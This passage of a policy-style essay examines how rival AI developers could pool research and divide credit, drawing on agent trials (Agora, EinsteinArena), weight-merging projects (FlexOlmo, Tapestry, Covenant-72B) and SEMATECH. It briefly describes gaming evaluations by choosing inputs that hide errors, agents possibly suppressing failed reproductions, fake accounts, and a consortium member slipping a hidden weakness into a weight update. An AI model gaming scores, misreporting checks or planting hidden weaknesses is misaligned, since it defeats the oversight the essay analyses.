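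Zanolini and Le also compared the code of successive records. In 80 of 86 comparisons, the new record deleted or replaced at least one line that other people had added. This shows that participants worked directly on each other's code, but not that they needed the earlier ideas. The speedrun's rules strongly encourage people to include others' unfinished proposals in a new record and don't mention payment. Recognition, or the work itself, was apparently enough to motivate contributors. They also had far less to lose by publishing than a frontier developer would.

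### Keeping hypotheses and neglected branches

A list of record results gives little information about ideas that nobody has tested or that somebody dropped too early. Agora, a system built at Nvidia, keeps such ideas in a shared history managed with git, the software programmers use to track versions of code. Each entry links to the entries it builds on and can be a result, an interpretation, an untested hypothesis, a report or a check of somebody else's result. Participants can search for the best results, open hypotheses, unchecked claims and branches that nobody has continued.

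*Agora* describes a trial in which 13 AI agents worked for nearly 12 days without assigned tasks. They had to give a small language model useful weights by drawing on 141 existing models, without training it. They made 1,703 contributions, including 203 hypotheses and 60 results marked as negative or null. The model's prediction error fell from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte, which closed 62% of the gap between random weights and a conventionally trained model of similar size.

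The best version descended from a chain of 144 earlier contributions, and 15 of the project's 17 accounts wrote part of that chain. In 115 of the 144 steps, one account built on another's work. Sharing therefore produced a result that no single agent had assembled. However, the first 18 of the 1,124 scored attempts achieved about 98% of the improvement.

The agents also posted 165 checks of 95 contributions by other accounts and reported no failures. This is partly because, in this task, the same code gives identical results on the same type of chip. But one checker confirmed a result even though the difference slightly exceeded the suggested tolerance, and an agent that failed to reproduce a result could have posted nothing.

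Agora gives a contribution 5 points each time another account builds directly on it. A contribution also gains 20 points when another account confirms it and 10 when one partly confirms it, and loses 20 if a check fails. Contributors can therefore keep earning recognition after a better version has appeared. The system ignores links between entries from the same account, but it can't detect when one participant controls two accounts. If the points were worth money, participants would have a reason to create fake accounts and build on their own work.

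The agents still crowded around similar ideas despite sharing their work. By 2 May, more than a third of all activity concerned one group of such ideas, though that figure depends on how broadly one defines a group. The organisers added views that highlighted neglected branches and told eight of the agents to consult them. Within hours, an agent working on a neglected part of the model found an edit that brought a simplified version to a score of 1.9297. The best score was then about 1.904, so a challenge that admitted only new records would have rejected the edit. An hour later, another agent added the edit to the leading version and set a record of 1.9028.

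Under a per-step rule, the second agent would have collected the whole payment for this record. The example also shows the value of including branches with worse scores in the shared record, but the gain was small, since everything the agents found after 2 May lowered the best score by only about 0.005. The trial cannot show whether the gain came from the new views or the new instructions, or how well the agents would have done without Agora.

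EinsteinArena, an open platform for AI agents, applies a similar approach to mathematics. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on the platform had found new best results for 11 problems by May 2026. Anyone can download the program that checks solutions. The platform doesn't store submissions that score below an agent's own best, but agents can describe failed and half-finished attempts on a discussion board.

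One of the problems is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size, without overlapping, in 11 dimensions. The best known arrangement had 593. One participant supplied a strong starting arrangement for 594, others refined it, and an agent called KawaiiCorgi found a better way to remove the remaining tiny overlaps and then made the arrangement exact. Bianchi and colleagues had agents extend the result to 604.

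### What other payment rules would have paid

Researchers can also use these records to calculate what each participant would have earned under a different rule. Zanolini and Le did this for one track of a challenge called QSB, in which 27 people made 44 successive improvements to a program that helps protect Bitcoin against quantum computers. QSB's organisers had published a $20,000 prize schedule, with prizes for the top three in each of two periods and $6,000 to be split equally among everyone who had raised the best score by at least 3%. Zanolini and Le applied this schedule and three other rules to the 24 people who were eligible for prizes.

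| Rule | Share going to the top three | Most one person could gain with fake identities | Most one person could gain by splitting a step | Pay for copying the final version and adding a tiny improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSB's prize schedule | 67% | $4,167 | $0 | $0 |
| Per-step rule | 48% | $0 | $0 | $2.48 |
| Everything to the last record holder | 100% | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Fixed bonus of $487.80 per accepted step | 39% | $0 | $488 | $488 |

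Under QSB's schedule, the winner of the second period could have divided their improvements between two names and won both first and second prize, earning $9,600 instead of $6,000. The largest gain, $4,167, would have come from splitting one person's work across three names and collecting several shares of the raffle. Two people could have gained $3,286 together by pretending to be one. Zanolini and Le don't claim that anybody did this. Their figures cover only one of QSB's two tracks, and the same winner came second on the combined ranking.

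The per-step rule removed all these opportunities but didn't settle how to divide the money fairly. An employee of one of the sponsoring companies had made an early improvement of 159%, which alone would have earned 44% of the budget if staff had been eligible for prizes. A consortium would face the same question if its organisers, or the member that supplied the original baseline, could also collect payments.

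The formula for pricing improvements matters just as much. Zanolini and Le divided an imaginary $10,000 among the speedrun's 91 steps in two ways. With a fixed price for each second saved, the first ten steps received 85% of the money and the last 41 received 3%. With a price based on the logarithm of the time, which pays equally for equal percentage improvements, the first ten received 43% and the last 41 received 27%.

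The first method pays $10,000 for about 2,665 seconds saved in total, or $3.75 per second. Muon saved 390 seconds and would have earned about $1,460. An AI system called Aster later cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, which would have earned $6. Under the logarithmic price, Muon would have earned about $550 and Aster about $39.

Members of a consortium would probably disagree about which curve to use. A firm with many unpublished methods could submit them as soon as the consortium opened, so it would probably prefer a curve that paid well for early progress. A firm that expected to make its discoveries later would want one that paid more for later progress. The members would need to agree on the curve before anybody knew who would benefit, but large developers may already have a good idea.

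These replays assume that people would have made the same improvements in the same order under any rule. A winner-take-all rule might have led some to hide their work until the last day, and generous rewards for early improvements might have attracted others sooner. The replays measure how a rule divides a fixed record of progress, but not how much progress it would have encouraged.

### A royalty that nobody could measure

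The per-step rule pays the inventors of Muon nothing for the later records that used it. A royalty based on removal tests could pay them, but somebody would have to score the system without the earlier change. Zanolini and Le tested whether such scoring is practical on better.codes, a challenge run by the Ethereum Foundation and Eigen Labs. Its participants prove stronger security guarantees for a type of cryptography, and a proof checker verifies each proof, so the scores are exact and free of noise.

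Zanolini and Le found 27 pairs in which one solver's proof directly followed another's and used definitions or results that the other had introduced. In the 24 pairs they could test, they deleted the earlier solver's material from the later proof, left everything else unchanged and tried to rebuild the proof. The rebuild failed in 22 pairs and ran past the one-hour limit in the other two.

The later solvers might still have managed without the deleted material. In one pair, it was just a new name for an existing type and a three-line result. In 21 pairs, Zanolini and Le could clearly trace the errors to the deletion. In 13 of these, the only parts that broke were the earlier solver's work, which the later solver had copied along with the rest and never changed.

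If the version without A's work won't run, it can't be scored, and the royalty can't be calculated. A consortium could treat the missing royalty as zero, but then A would lose its payment when B had relied on A's code most directly. B could also deliberately make its code depend on A's so that the version without A's work wouldn't run.

The other option is to assume that B's entire gain depended on A. That would overpay A for a three-line result, and B could avoid the charge by rewriting those lines under different names. When Zanolini and Le applied this assumption to the 20 confirmed pairs on the largest leaderboard, a royalty of half the gain moved only 3.5% of the total budget between solvers. Most of the steps it covered were small. Across the challenge, 15 of 101 submissions used nothing that another solver had named, and their median gain was 0.32 bits of security, compared with 0.02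 for the rest. The solvers behind some of the largest advances would therefore have owed no royalty, even if earlier work had inspired them.

Removal can work when a change is a separate component that someone can switch off. Zanolini and Le ran a small language model's training program with every combination of three such changes switched on or off. A consortium could require members to submit their work in this form, but there is no obvious way to switch off a new design that replaces the old one throughout a program. Most speedrun records came from directly editing other people's code, and Zanolini and Le did not test whether earlier changes could be removed from that code.

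### Passing the test without improving the circuit

A per-step rule also depends on the score being hard to manipulate. ECDSA.Fail's evaluator derives its 9,024 test inputs from a digital fingerprint of the submitted circuit, so participants can't see the inputs before they have a complete circuit. But the circuit contains a 48-bit number that changes its fingerprint without changing its function. Participants can try different numbers on their own computers until they get a favourable set of inputs, then submit that version.

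Of the 400 changes that Long and colleagues classified, 19 did nothing else, and about half of the changes they audited combined a new number with a change to the circuit. A favourable set can make a circuit appear to use fewer gates, and it can also hide errors. The best circuit on 26 July gave wrong answers for 0.192% of random inputs, which would mean about 17 errors in a typical test. The chance of drawing a test with no errors is

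$$(1 - 0.00192)^{9024} \approx 3 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 34 million. With some 281 trillion numbers to choose from, a participant can find such a test. An error rate of 1% would be too high to hide this way, because the chance would fall to about one in $2^{131}$.

The rules allowed a few errors, and counting the extra runs those errors would require raises the best score only from 1.496 billion to 1.499 billion. Most of the 86% improvement was therefore real. But under a rule that paid for each step, someone could have collected payments for new numbers alone. Zanolini and Le suggest choosing the inputs after submission, from a random source that participants can't influence.

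The speedrun has a related weakness, because participants decide how many training runs to make and which logs to submit. A consortium could avoid this by running the tests itself, at its own expense. The organisers of a challenge to speed up chip software, which Zanolini and Le also examined, rerun the top 25 entries on data that participants haven't seen. In November 2026 they added a review of the finalists' code by the software's maintainers.

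### Research that one score can't capture

Long and colleagues conclude that this way of working works best for problems with reliable, inexpensive tests, where participants can publish intermediate results and pursue independent routes. Some parts of AI development, such as making a training program run faster, fit that description. Testing new methods on frontier models does not, because full training runs are too expensive to repeat for each submission, and a gain on a small model may disappear on a large one.

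Participants can also keep improving their scores on a test that takes little compute long after the gains have stopped being very informative. In the Agora trial, the last record improved on the previous one by 0.0000003 bits per byte, while the same code's score could differ by about 0.001 between two types of chip. The agents had also selected every change using the same 200 texts, so some of the later gains may have been specific to those texts.

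A single score also fixes in advance how much each quality matters. ECDSA.Fail values halving the number of qubits the same as halving the number of gates, although the better choice depends on the machine. AI developers care about capability, running costs, reliability and safety, and they disagree about how to trade these off. If the score omits safety, a per-step rule gives full reward to an improvement that makes the model more dangerous.

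Some improvements require changes that first make the score worse. ECDSA.Fail's participants sometimes told their agents to rebuild a whole component and accept more qubits, more gates or even errors until the new design was finished. They had to do this outside the main leaderboard, which couldn't reward the intermediate steps. One person with a few agents can do this for a small circuit. A new design for a frontier model might take months and a large share of a member's chips, and the member would have little reason to disclose it before it beat the baseline.

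Research may also change the problem itself. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) argues that open-ended mathematics requires researchers to find new ways to represent a problem, pose intermediate questions and connect subjects that seem unrelated. EinsteinArena's sphere problem required some of this work. Agents reached 600 spheres fairly easily with the method that had produced 594, but to reach 604 they had to study what the earlier arrangements had in common and search a larger class of structures. The score could confirm that 604 was better than 600, but agents received no credit for working out where to look.

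## Reusing trained model components across several branches

Participants in the public challenges shared code, which anyone could read, edit and run again. But much of what a frontier developer can contribute is in the weights of a trained model, and a rival that receives only the method has to repeat the training. In the three-firm example, C would have to use its own compute to apply A's method before its branch improved. If A could hand over a trained component, C could skip that training, and A might not have to show anyone its data or explain how it trained the component.

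Members can share trained work in three ways. One firm can send a weight update, which others add to their own copy of the same model. It can send an expert module, a separately trained part that a larger model uses for some of its input. Or several sites can train copies of one model at the same time and average their weights at intervals. All three normally depend on a common starting point. If two companies train models from scratch, the 5,000th weight in one doesn't correspond to the 5,000th weight in the other, so an update made for OpenAI's model would amount to random changes in Google's. Rivals would first have to agree on a base model.

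### When two updates conflict

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the base model and $\theta_i$ the weights after firm $i$ has trained it further. Firm $i$'s update is $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$. Anyone with the base can add the updates of A and B to it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_A \tau_A + \lambda_B \tau_B,$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ set how strongly to apply each one. If both are 1, the new model contains both updates in full. If both are one half, it is the average of the two firms' models.

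A toy model has three weights, all equal to 10. A's task depends on the first two weights, and the model does it best when they are 14 and 12. B's task depends on the first and third, and the model does it best when they are 6 and 12. The error on each task is the sum of the two weights' squared distances from their ideal values.

| Model | Weights | Error on A's task | Error on B's task |
|---|---|---|---|
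| Base | 10, 10, 10 | 20 | 20 |
| A's model | 14, 12, 10 | 0 | 68 |
| B's model | 6, 10, 12 | 68 | 0 |
| Base plus both updates | 10, 12, 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Average of the two models | 10, 11, 11 | 17 | 17 |

Each firm eliminated its own error, but the combined model keeps only a fifth of each firm's gain. A raised the first weight by 4 and B lowered it by 4, so the two changes cancel. Averaging also halves the changes that didn't conflict.

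A real model has billions of weights, so updates can overlap less, but they still interfere with each other. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) took a language model with 7 billion weights and trained separate copies on mathematics, code and educational text. The mathematics copy scored 50.4 on mathematics tests, up from 8.1 for the original. When they averaged the models' weights, the resulting model scored only 17.5 on those tests.

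### Modules that members train separately

FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues developed at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, keeps each member's training in its own part of the model. The approach goes back to Branch-Train-Merge, in which developers train copies of one model on different kinds of text and combine the copies' predictions. FlexOlmo instead combines the separately trained parts inside one model, using a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer in this design contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each piece of text.

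A member with private data adds a module as follows:

1. The member downloads the public model and gives every layer two experts, both copies of the public model's own block.
2. It freezes one copy, along with everything else it took from the public model, and trains the other on its private data.
3. It also trains a router embedding, a list of numbers that helps the router recognise text the module is good at.
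4. It hands over the trained experts and the embedding, but not the data.

Every member trains its module next to the same frozen public expert, so the modules learn to work with that expert and, through it, with each other. In a test with four sources of data, a version without this step averaged 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9, while versions with it averaged 44.4 to 47.8.

The router scores each expert by multiplying its embedding by $x$, the model's internal representation of the text. The $k$ experts with the highest scores then process $x$, and the layer's output is

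$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x)_i)\, M_i(x),$$

where $M_i$ is expert $i$, $r(x)_i$ is its score, and the softmax function turns scores into proportions. Adding a member means adding its experts and one more embedding to the router. Each embedding has competed only against the public expert, however, and never against another member's. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a little from every member's score, so that a module has to beat the public expert by some margin before the router prefers it. They can also tune the router afterward on public texts that resemble each member's data, which raises results slightly.

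The full version combined the public model with seven modules, trained on mathematics, code, educational text, news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts. Each member's module took 50 billion tokens (pieces of words) of further training.

| Model | Average score | Mathematics | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Specialist in that subject | – | 53.1 | 21.0 | 77.7 |
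| Branch-Train-Merge | 47.6 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

FlexOlmo kept most of the mathematics specialist's skill and beat the news specialist on the news task, but it did worse on code than the simpler method. Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the averages they print show a gain of 24%. Every specialist did worse than the public model on average, so no member could have matched the combined model by training on its own data alone.

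Members lose some performance by keeping their data separate. In the test with four sources, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained jointly on everyone's data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, which covered only half the data, and 51.5 with twice as much computation, which covered all of it. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run. In another test, it outscored a conventional model trained with equal computation, 52.8 to 49.8, but needed 2.5 times as much computation to answer.

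A member can withdraw by having the consortium delete its experts and embedding, and nobody has to retrain the rest. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. Deletion might not fully reassure rivals, though. If C has downloaded A's module, A depends on C to delete that copy, and C may already have trained another model on the combined system's answers.

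Modules that can be switched off cleanly also make it practical to base royalties on removal tests. Seven FlexOlmo modules have only 128 possible combinations, all of which run, so a consortium could test every one and calculate exact Shapley values without retraining. It could also pay A for as long as C's branch used A's module. Counting how often the router calls each module would take less computation, but members train their own router embeddings and could shape them to attract more text than the modules' usefulness justifies.

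Shi and colleagues trained all the modules themselves and used public text to stand in for private data, so nobody in the experiment had a reason to withhold the best data or submit a poor module.

### When the base is replaced

All this work is tied to one base model, and frontier developers replace theirs often. Suppose A has made an update for version 1 of the shared baseline and the consortium moves to version 2. A can repeat the training, or it can try adding the old update to the new version:

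$$\theta_{2,\text{tuned}} = \theta_2 + (\theta_{1,\text{tuned}} - \theta_1).$$

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tested this and found substantial improvements, including for particular languages, without full retraining. It worked best when the two versions were linearly connected, which roughly means that no model on the straight line between their weights performs badly. A new version is more likely to meet this condition if it continues the old one's training than if it is trained from scratch. Even if the transferred update isn't good enough by itself, it can give further training a better starting point.

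Moving an update between versions trained from scratch is harder, because a network's internal units have no fixed order and two networks can do the same computation with their units arranged differently. If unit 1 in the old version does the work of unit 7 in the new one, adding the old update as it is changes the wrong unit. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes matching up the units of the two versions before moving the update, a method called "re-basin" that needs no retraining or extra data. For versions with different numbers of layers, it suggests removing layers from the deeper one or repeating the last block of the shallower one. It also warns that developers have to check the updated model for new errors and biases.

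Transfer therefore gets less reliable as the new base becomes more different, and after a large design change A may be able to carry over only its data, code and test results. FlexOlmo's modules have the same weakness, since each was trained to work with one particular public expert. A consortium that pays for the use of trained components would have to decide what happens to A's credit when the base changes. If B moves A's update to version 2, both have a claim to credit. Members that earn a lot from old components might oppose a better base because it would make those components obsolete.

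### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry is the most developed attempt to build a consortium around shared weights. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs the project. Its *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes how about 30 researchers and institutional partners planned the project in Paris in May 2026. They wanted to give countries and institutions an alternative to renting a model from a leading developer or building a weaker one alone.

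The design has one shared base model and a separate derivative for each member, which that member owns. In outline:

1. Every member receives the shared base.
2. Each trains it further on its own data and keeps the result as the start of its own model.
3. Members send back weight updates, which the project calls weight deltas, for review.
4. A central coordinator combines the accepted updates into a new base, and the cycle repeats.

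Members can make their data public, let the consortium train on it without passing it on, keep it on their own machines and share only the updates, or use it only in their own derivative. According to a reference document from AI Alliance (2026), members would train for hundreds or thousands of steps between exchanges, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough to carry the updates. Conventional training requires chips to exchange information after every step or every few steps.

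Anyone may contribute, but a central coordinator integrates the contributions and needs merge rights to do so. Tapestry's planners worried about what they call capture, in which one party gains control and takes the shared model away from the rest. Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, wanted to guard against this "through the architecture and not just policy". The main protection is that each member holds its own working model. If the coordinator changed its terms, a member would lose future improvements but could continue from the last version it had.

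The planners borrowed other protections from open-source software, including a history of every contribution, review by maintainers and the ability to roll back single updates. Rolling back the latest update is easy, but rolling back an older one is harder. Suppose the base contains $\theta_0 + \tau_A + \tau_B$, and B trained its update on a version that already contained A's. Subtracting $\tau_A$ leaves $\theta_0 + \tau_B$, a model that B never trained or tested. The coordinator could instead return to the version before A's update and have everyone redo the later training, which might be very expensive. FlexOlmo avoids this problem because no member trains its module on top of another's.

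AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* describes a small prototype in which the coordinator rejects updates below a minimum quality and caps any one member's influence on the result. If three members would ordinarily have weights of 60%, 20% and 20% in the average, a 40% cap would reduce the largest member's weight to 40% and raise the others' to 30% each. A member could get around the cap by using fake identities. A frontier developer that supplies most of the chips and data also might not accept having less influence than its share of the contributions. The prototype uses a tiny model and is not presented as offering formal privacy or governance ready for real use.

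Tapestry hasn't settled how to credit contributors. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* promises them "recognition & contribution accounting", along with access to improved base models, the right to make derivatives and a voice in governance. AI Alliance's *Work Groups* makes a governance group responsible for contribution credit and decision rights. AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group* still lists as an open question how to weight contributions without letting anyone capture the project. The training group also wants the first base model to be replaceable, and it has to work with another group on how members' own work would survive the change.

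### The first trial across three countries

Tapestry finished its first trial, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models in two experiments. The sites exchanged only weights and kept their training data on site.

In the trial, halving the number of merges while holding the total amount of training constant made the result about a third worse. Copies that train apart for longer presumably drift further from each other and conflict more when merged, as the updates in the toy model did. Tapestry's design relies on infrequent exchange, so it needs a merge schedule that slow connections can support and that doesn't reduce quality too much.

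Unequal hardware also limited what the sites gained from each other. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first, having merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Among frontier developers, the firm with the most compute might likewise gain the least from a shared training schedule, and would lose the most by waiting. Tapestry limited how long any site waited for another, and a site whose partner disconnected continued with the latest update it had.

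The attempt to tune models to a culture failed. Further training on culturally grounded text changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, by jneums (2026), a contributor to Tapestry's code, describes an earlier test for the project that shows how hard it is to establish even the survey effect. One copy of a 4-billion-weight model trained on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as law, religion and family, and a comparison copy trained on Arabic articles about neutral subjects such as weather and sport.

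Across four samples of articles, the first model's answers moved 0.051 further on the test's scale toward those typical of Egypt than the second's did (standard deviation 0.017). But the first model's total movement was 0.039, below the pass mark of 0.05 that the plan had set in advance, so the test counted as a failure. In a model already trained to follow instructions, the difference disappeared. A consortium that paid for movement in survey answers could easily have rewarded training that made no difference to users.

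AI Alliance scheduled Milestone One for September to November 2026. It was meant to extend training from two sites to many, work out how often very unequal sites should merge, and close the gap between survey answers and behaviour. AI Alliance had announced no results on its blog by 30 November. The Indian AI developer BharatGen, Monash University and several smaller technical partners take part in Tapestry, but no leading frontier developer does. The members mostly want models for different countries and languages, so they compete much less directly than OpenAI and Google do.

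### Paying for training updates

Tapestry's members know one another, but Covenant-72B let anyone with suitable hardware help train a model with 72 billion weights. The run began in September 2025 and aimed to train on at least 1.2 trillion tokens. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* reports more than 20 participants, each of whom needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or the equivalent, to be competitive.

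Participants trained copies of the model and exchanged heavily compressed updates through online storage. A blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls, held the location of each participant's storage. Communication added only 6% to the training time. Other participants, called validators, put up a financial stake, monitored the quality of the updates and assigned rewards. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), the rewards depended only on analysis of the compressed updates. Under this reward scheme, called Gauntlet, validators therefore did not have to trust participants' accounts of their work or inspect their machines.

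The simplest way to score an update is to add it to the current model and measure how much the error $L$ falls on text the participant hasn't seen:

$$s_i = L(\theta) - L(\theta + \tau_i).$$

In the toy model, the base has a total error of 40 across the two tasks. Adding only A's update raises this to 68, because it damages B's task more than it improves A's. Adding only B's update has the same effect with the tasks swapped. Adding both lowers the total to 32. A validator that tested each update separately would therefore reject both, even though together they reduce the error. If the test covered only A's task, A's update would score 20 and B's would score −48.

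This matters more in a consortium whose members contribute different specialities than in one where all participants train on the same kind of text, as they did in the first 1.2 trillion tokens of Covenant-72B. Participants who train on the same kind of text produce updates that mostly change the model in the same direction. A member with rare medical records might score badly on a general test and well on a medical one, but it may be the only member able to write the medical test. The members would again have to agree in advance on how much each test counts.

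Copying is a problem here too, because a copy of a good update, tested alone, would lower the error almost as much as the original. A validator could reduce this risk by measuring how much each update lowers the error after the others have been added, but then two honest participants who had learned the same thing would both earn little.

Payment for updates mainly rewards computation, and participants can keep their methods secret. Covenant AI couldn't measure exactly how many tokens participants processed, because it saw only their updates. Some participants sped up the training code or used better hardware, and the organisers usually noticed and responded by shortening the time allowed for each round. The scheme, as Covenant AI describes it, doesn't pay participants for explaining how they became faster. A consortium that wanted members to share such improvements would need to reward sharing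 separately.

Open participation also left central control in place. The validator with the largest stake, or the most trusted one, kept the official copy of the model that newcomers and stragglers used to catch up. When validators ran out of memory, participants could fall out of step with the rest. Still, *Covenant-72B* (2026) found the finished model broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, even though participants joined and left during training. The comparison included Meta's LLaMA-2, from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about whether the method could keep up with the current frontier.

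### What an update reveals

A weight update can contain traces of the raw data used in training. AI Alliance's reference document cites experiments that reconstructed training examples from the updates exchanged at every step of conventional training. It predicts less leakage from Tapestry's updates, because each one combines hundreds or thousands of steps, which dilutes the influence of any single example. That reasoning favours infrequent merging, but more frequent merging gave better results in Milestone Zero. Members may therefore have to trade off model quality against data privacy.

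Shi and colleagues measured leakage from a finished module. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it continue the text ten times. A document counted as extracted if any attempt reproduced the text almost exactly. The extraction rate was 1.6% for the model trained only on mathematics and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module. It was 0.1% for a public model that had not been trained on the data, because some texts are easy to guess. The mathematics module was trained on its data three times instead of once, so they think these rates are probably an upper limit for their modules.

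Even 0.7% could be too much for a hospital, since it would mean 7 documents in every 1,000. The test also covered only one kind of attack, and a rival that held A's module could study it for years with better methods. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a way of training that puts a mathematical limit on how much any single example can affect the weights. Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and it protects individual examples rather than commercial secrets. A rival could still learn from A's module that a certain kind of data greatly improves a certain skill, and then look for similar data.

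According to the technical website for AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the project's groups are also considering secure aggregation, in which the coordinator receives only the sum of the members' updates. The coordinator therefore can't review, score or later roll back an individual member's update. The website also lists trusted execution, which processes data inside protected hardware that even the machine's owner can't inspect. A consortium could run its quality tests there and release only the scores and the combined model. But members would have to trust the hardware, and reviewers still couldn't examine a suspicious update by hand.

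Dean Wampler, who co-leads Tapestry's architecture, has named unequal hardware, the merging method and the memorisation of private data as hard parts of the design, according to AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*. A consortium of rivals would also face the risk of sabotage. A member could submit an update that improves every test score but contains a hidden weakness, and the update would still meet a minimum quality requirement.

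### The distance from frontier training

These trials were very small by the standards of the leading developers. Shi and colleagues trained FlexOlmo's public model on 512 H100 chips in three days. By Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, all the company's chips running at once could have supplied that much chip time in about 80 seconds. Twenty participants with eight B200s each would have given Covenant-72B 160 chips. Even if each B200 did the work of three H100s, OpenAI had more than 3,000 times as much computing power by the same estimate.

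That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because OpenAI divides its chips among customers, experiments and several models. But a tenth of its chips would still be over 300 times what Covenant-72B used. Tapestry planned to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt frontier scale in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if it found enough compute, data and money.

The trials also differ from frontier work because most of them trained models to predict text, while a growing share of progress at the frontier comes from post-training. Covenant AI is building a separate system for post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Rivals could use small models to study whether updates from that kind of training combine as well as FlexOlmo's modules did, before any of them had to share the weights of a large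 model.

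## What past industrial and scientific consortia achieved

FlexOlmo and Tapestry were tested by researchers who had little to lose by sharing with one another. In other industries, direct competitors have pooled research or patents, sometimes for decades, and economists have tried to measure the results. This is hard mainly because firms usually choose whether to join. If members do more research than outsiders, the consortium may have caused the difference, or it may have attracted firms that already did more. Every estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what members would have done alone.

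### SEMATECH

In 1987, American chip makers that were losing ground to Japanese rivals founded SEMATECH, a consortium for semiconductor manufacturing technology. Its 14 members included Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and AMD. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and that the US Defense Department paid just under half of a yearly budget of about $200 million. The minimum and maximum favoured large firms, since a company with sales of $50 million would have paid 2% of them and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5%. Smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

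SEMATECH's members pooled research on how to manufacture chips, but kept their own research programmes and competed on products. The consortium itself did not design or sell chips. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from members, for 6 to 30 months each. Executives told government auditors that technology spread most easily when people worked together. A consortium of AI developers might likewise find that a written description of a training method conveys only part of what its inventors know.

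At first, members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's results for two years, and suppliers that developed equipment with its help could not sell it to non-members for one year. Non-members and suppliers objected strongly to the delay on equipment, and SEMATECH suspended it in 1991. It later dropped the exclusive licences too. Members kept only the right to buy new equipment first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months.

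By then SEMATECH had also changed its purpose. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half that year's budget. Members could help a common supplier without showing each other their production methods, but the supplier could eventually sell the improved machines to anyone. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years.

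LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that it had given up developing processes for more advanced chips to give money to equipment companies. SEMATECH required two years' notice, which gave the remaining members time to adjust. Frontier developers release new models far more often than every two years, so few would agree to stay that long in a consortium that had stopped helping them.

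### Did SEMATECH's members do less research?

Irwin and Klenow compared two explanations of why firms joined the consortium. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members promise to fund research that benefits the whole industry but that none would fund alone, so their total research spending rises. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop duplicating each other's research, so their total spending falls.

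Sharing research through SEMATECH could save its members money because all 14 firms use the same results. Suppose the firms are equal in size, each pays 1% of its sales, and the government doubles the total. SEMATECH then spends an amount equal to 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar it spends is worth only as much to a member as 10 cents of the member's own research, the member can cut its research spending by 2.8% of sales and lose nothing. After paying its 1% dues, it saves 1.8% of sales.

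The data covered 71 firms between 1970 and 1993. The data included only 6 of the consortium's 14 members, because companies such as IBM had other main businesses.

| Research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Other firms | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Members' spending rose, but by much less than other firms' spending, partly because new firms with large research budgets had entered the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore allowed for each firm's usual level of spending, its age, its spending the year before and changes that affected the whole industry. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales, or roughly $300 million a year for the members in the sample. They took this as support for the sharing hypothesis. They also asked all the members, but only five replied. Three said joining had not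 affected their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with some of the original data and found serious problems. Two sets of results were swapped in the published table, and one estimate, printed as a fall of about 1% of sales, came out close to zero. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make semiconductors. They added 46 firms and five years of data, but the estimates still varied widely with the choice of firms and statistical method. Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, and that the model did not fit the data well.

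They also disputed what a fall in spending would mean. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that commit to a joint research budget may lower it if little of their research leaks to rivals, so lower spending doesn't rule out commitment. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two firms each need $90 million of preliminary research and $30 million of their own development to create a product that will bring in $100 million. Neither would start alone. If they split the preliminary research, each pays $75 million, both go ahead, and total spending rises from nothing to $150 million.

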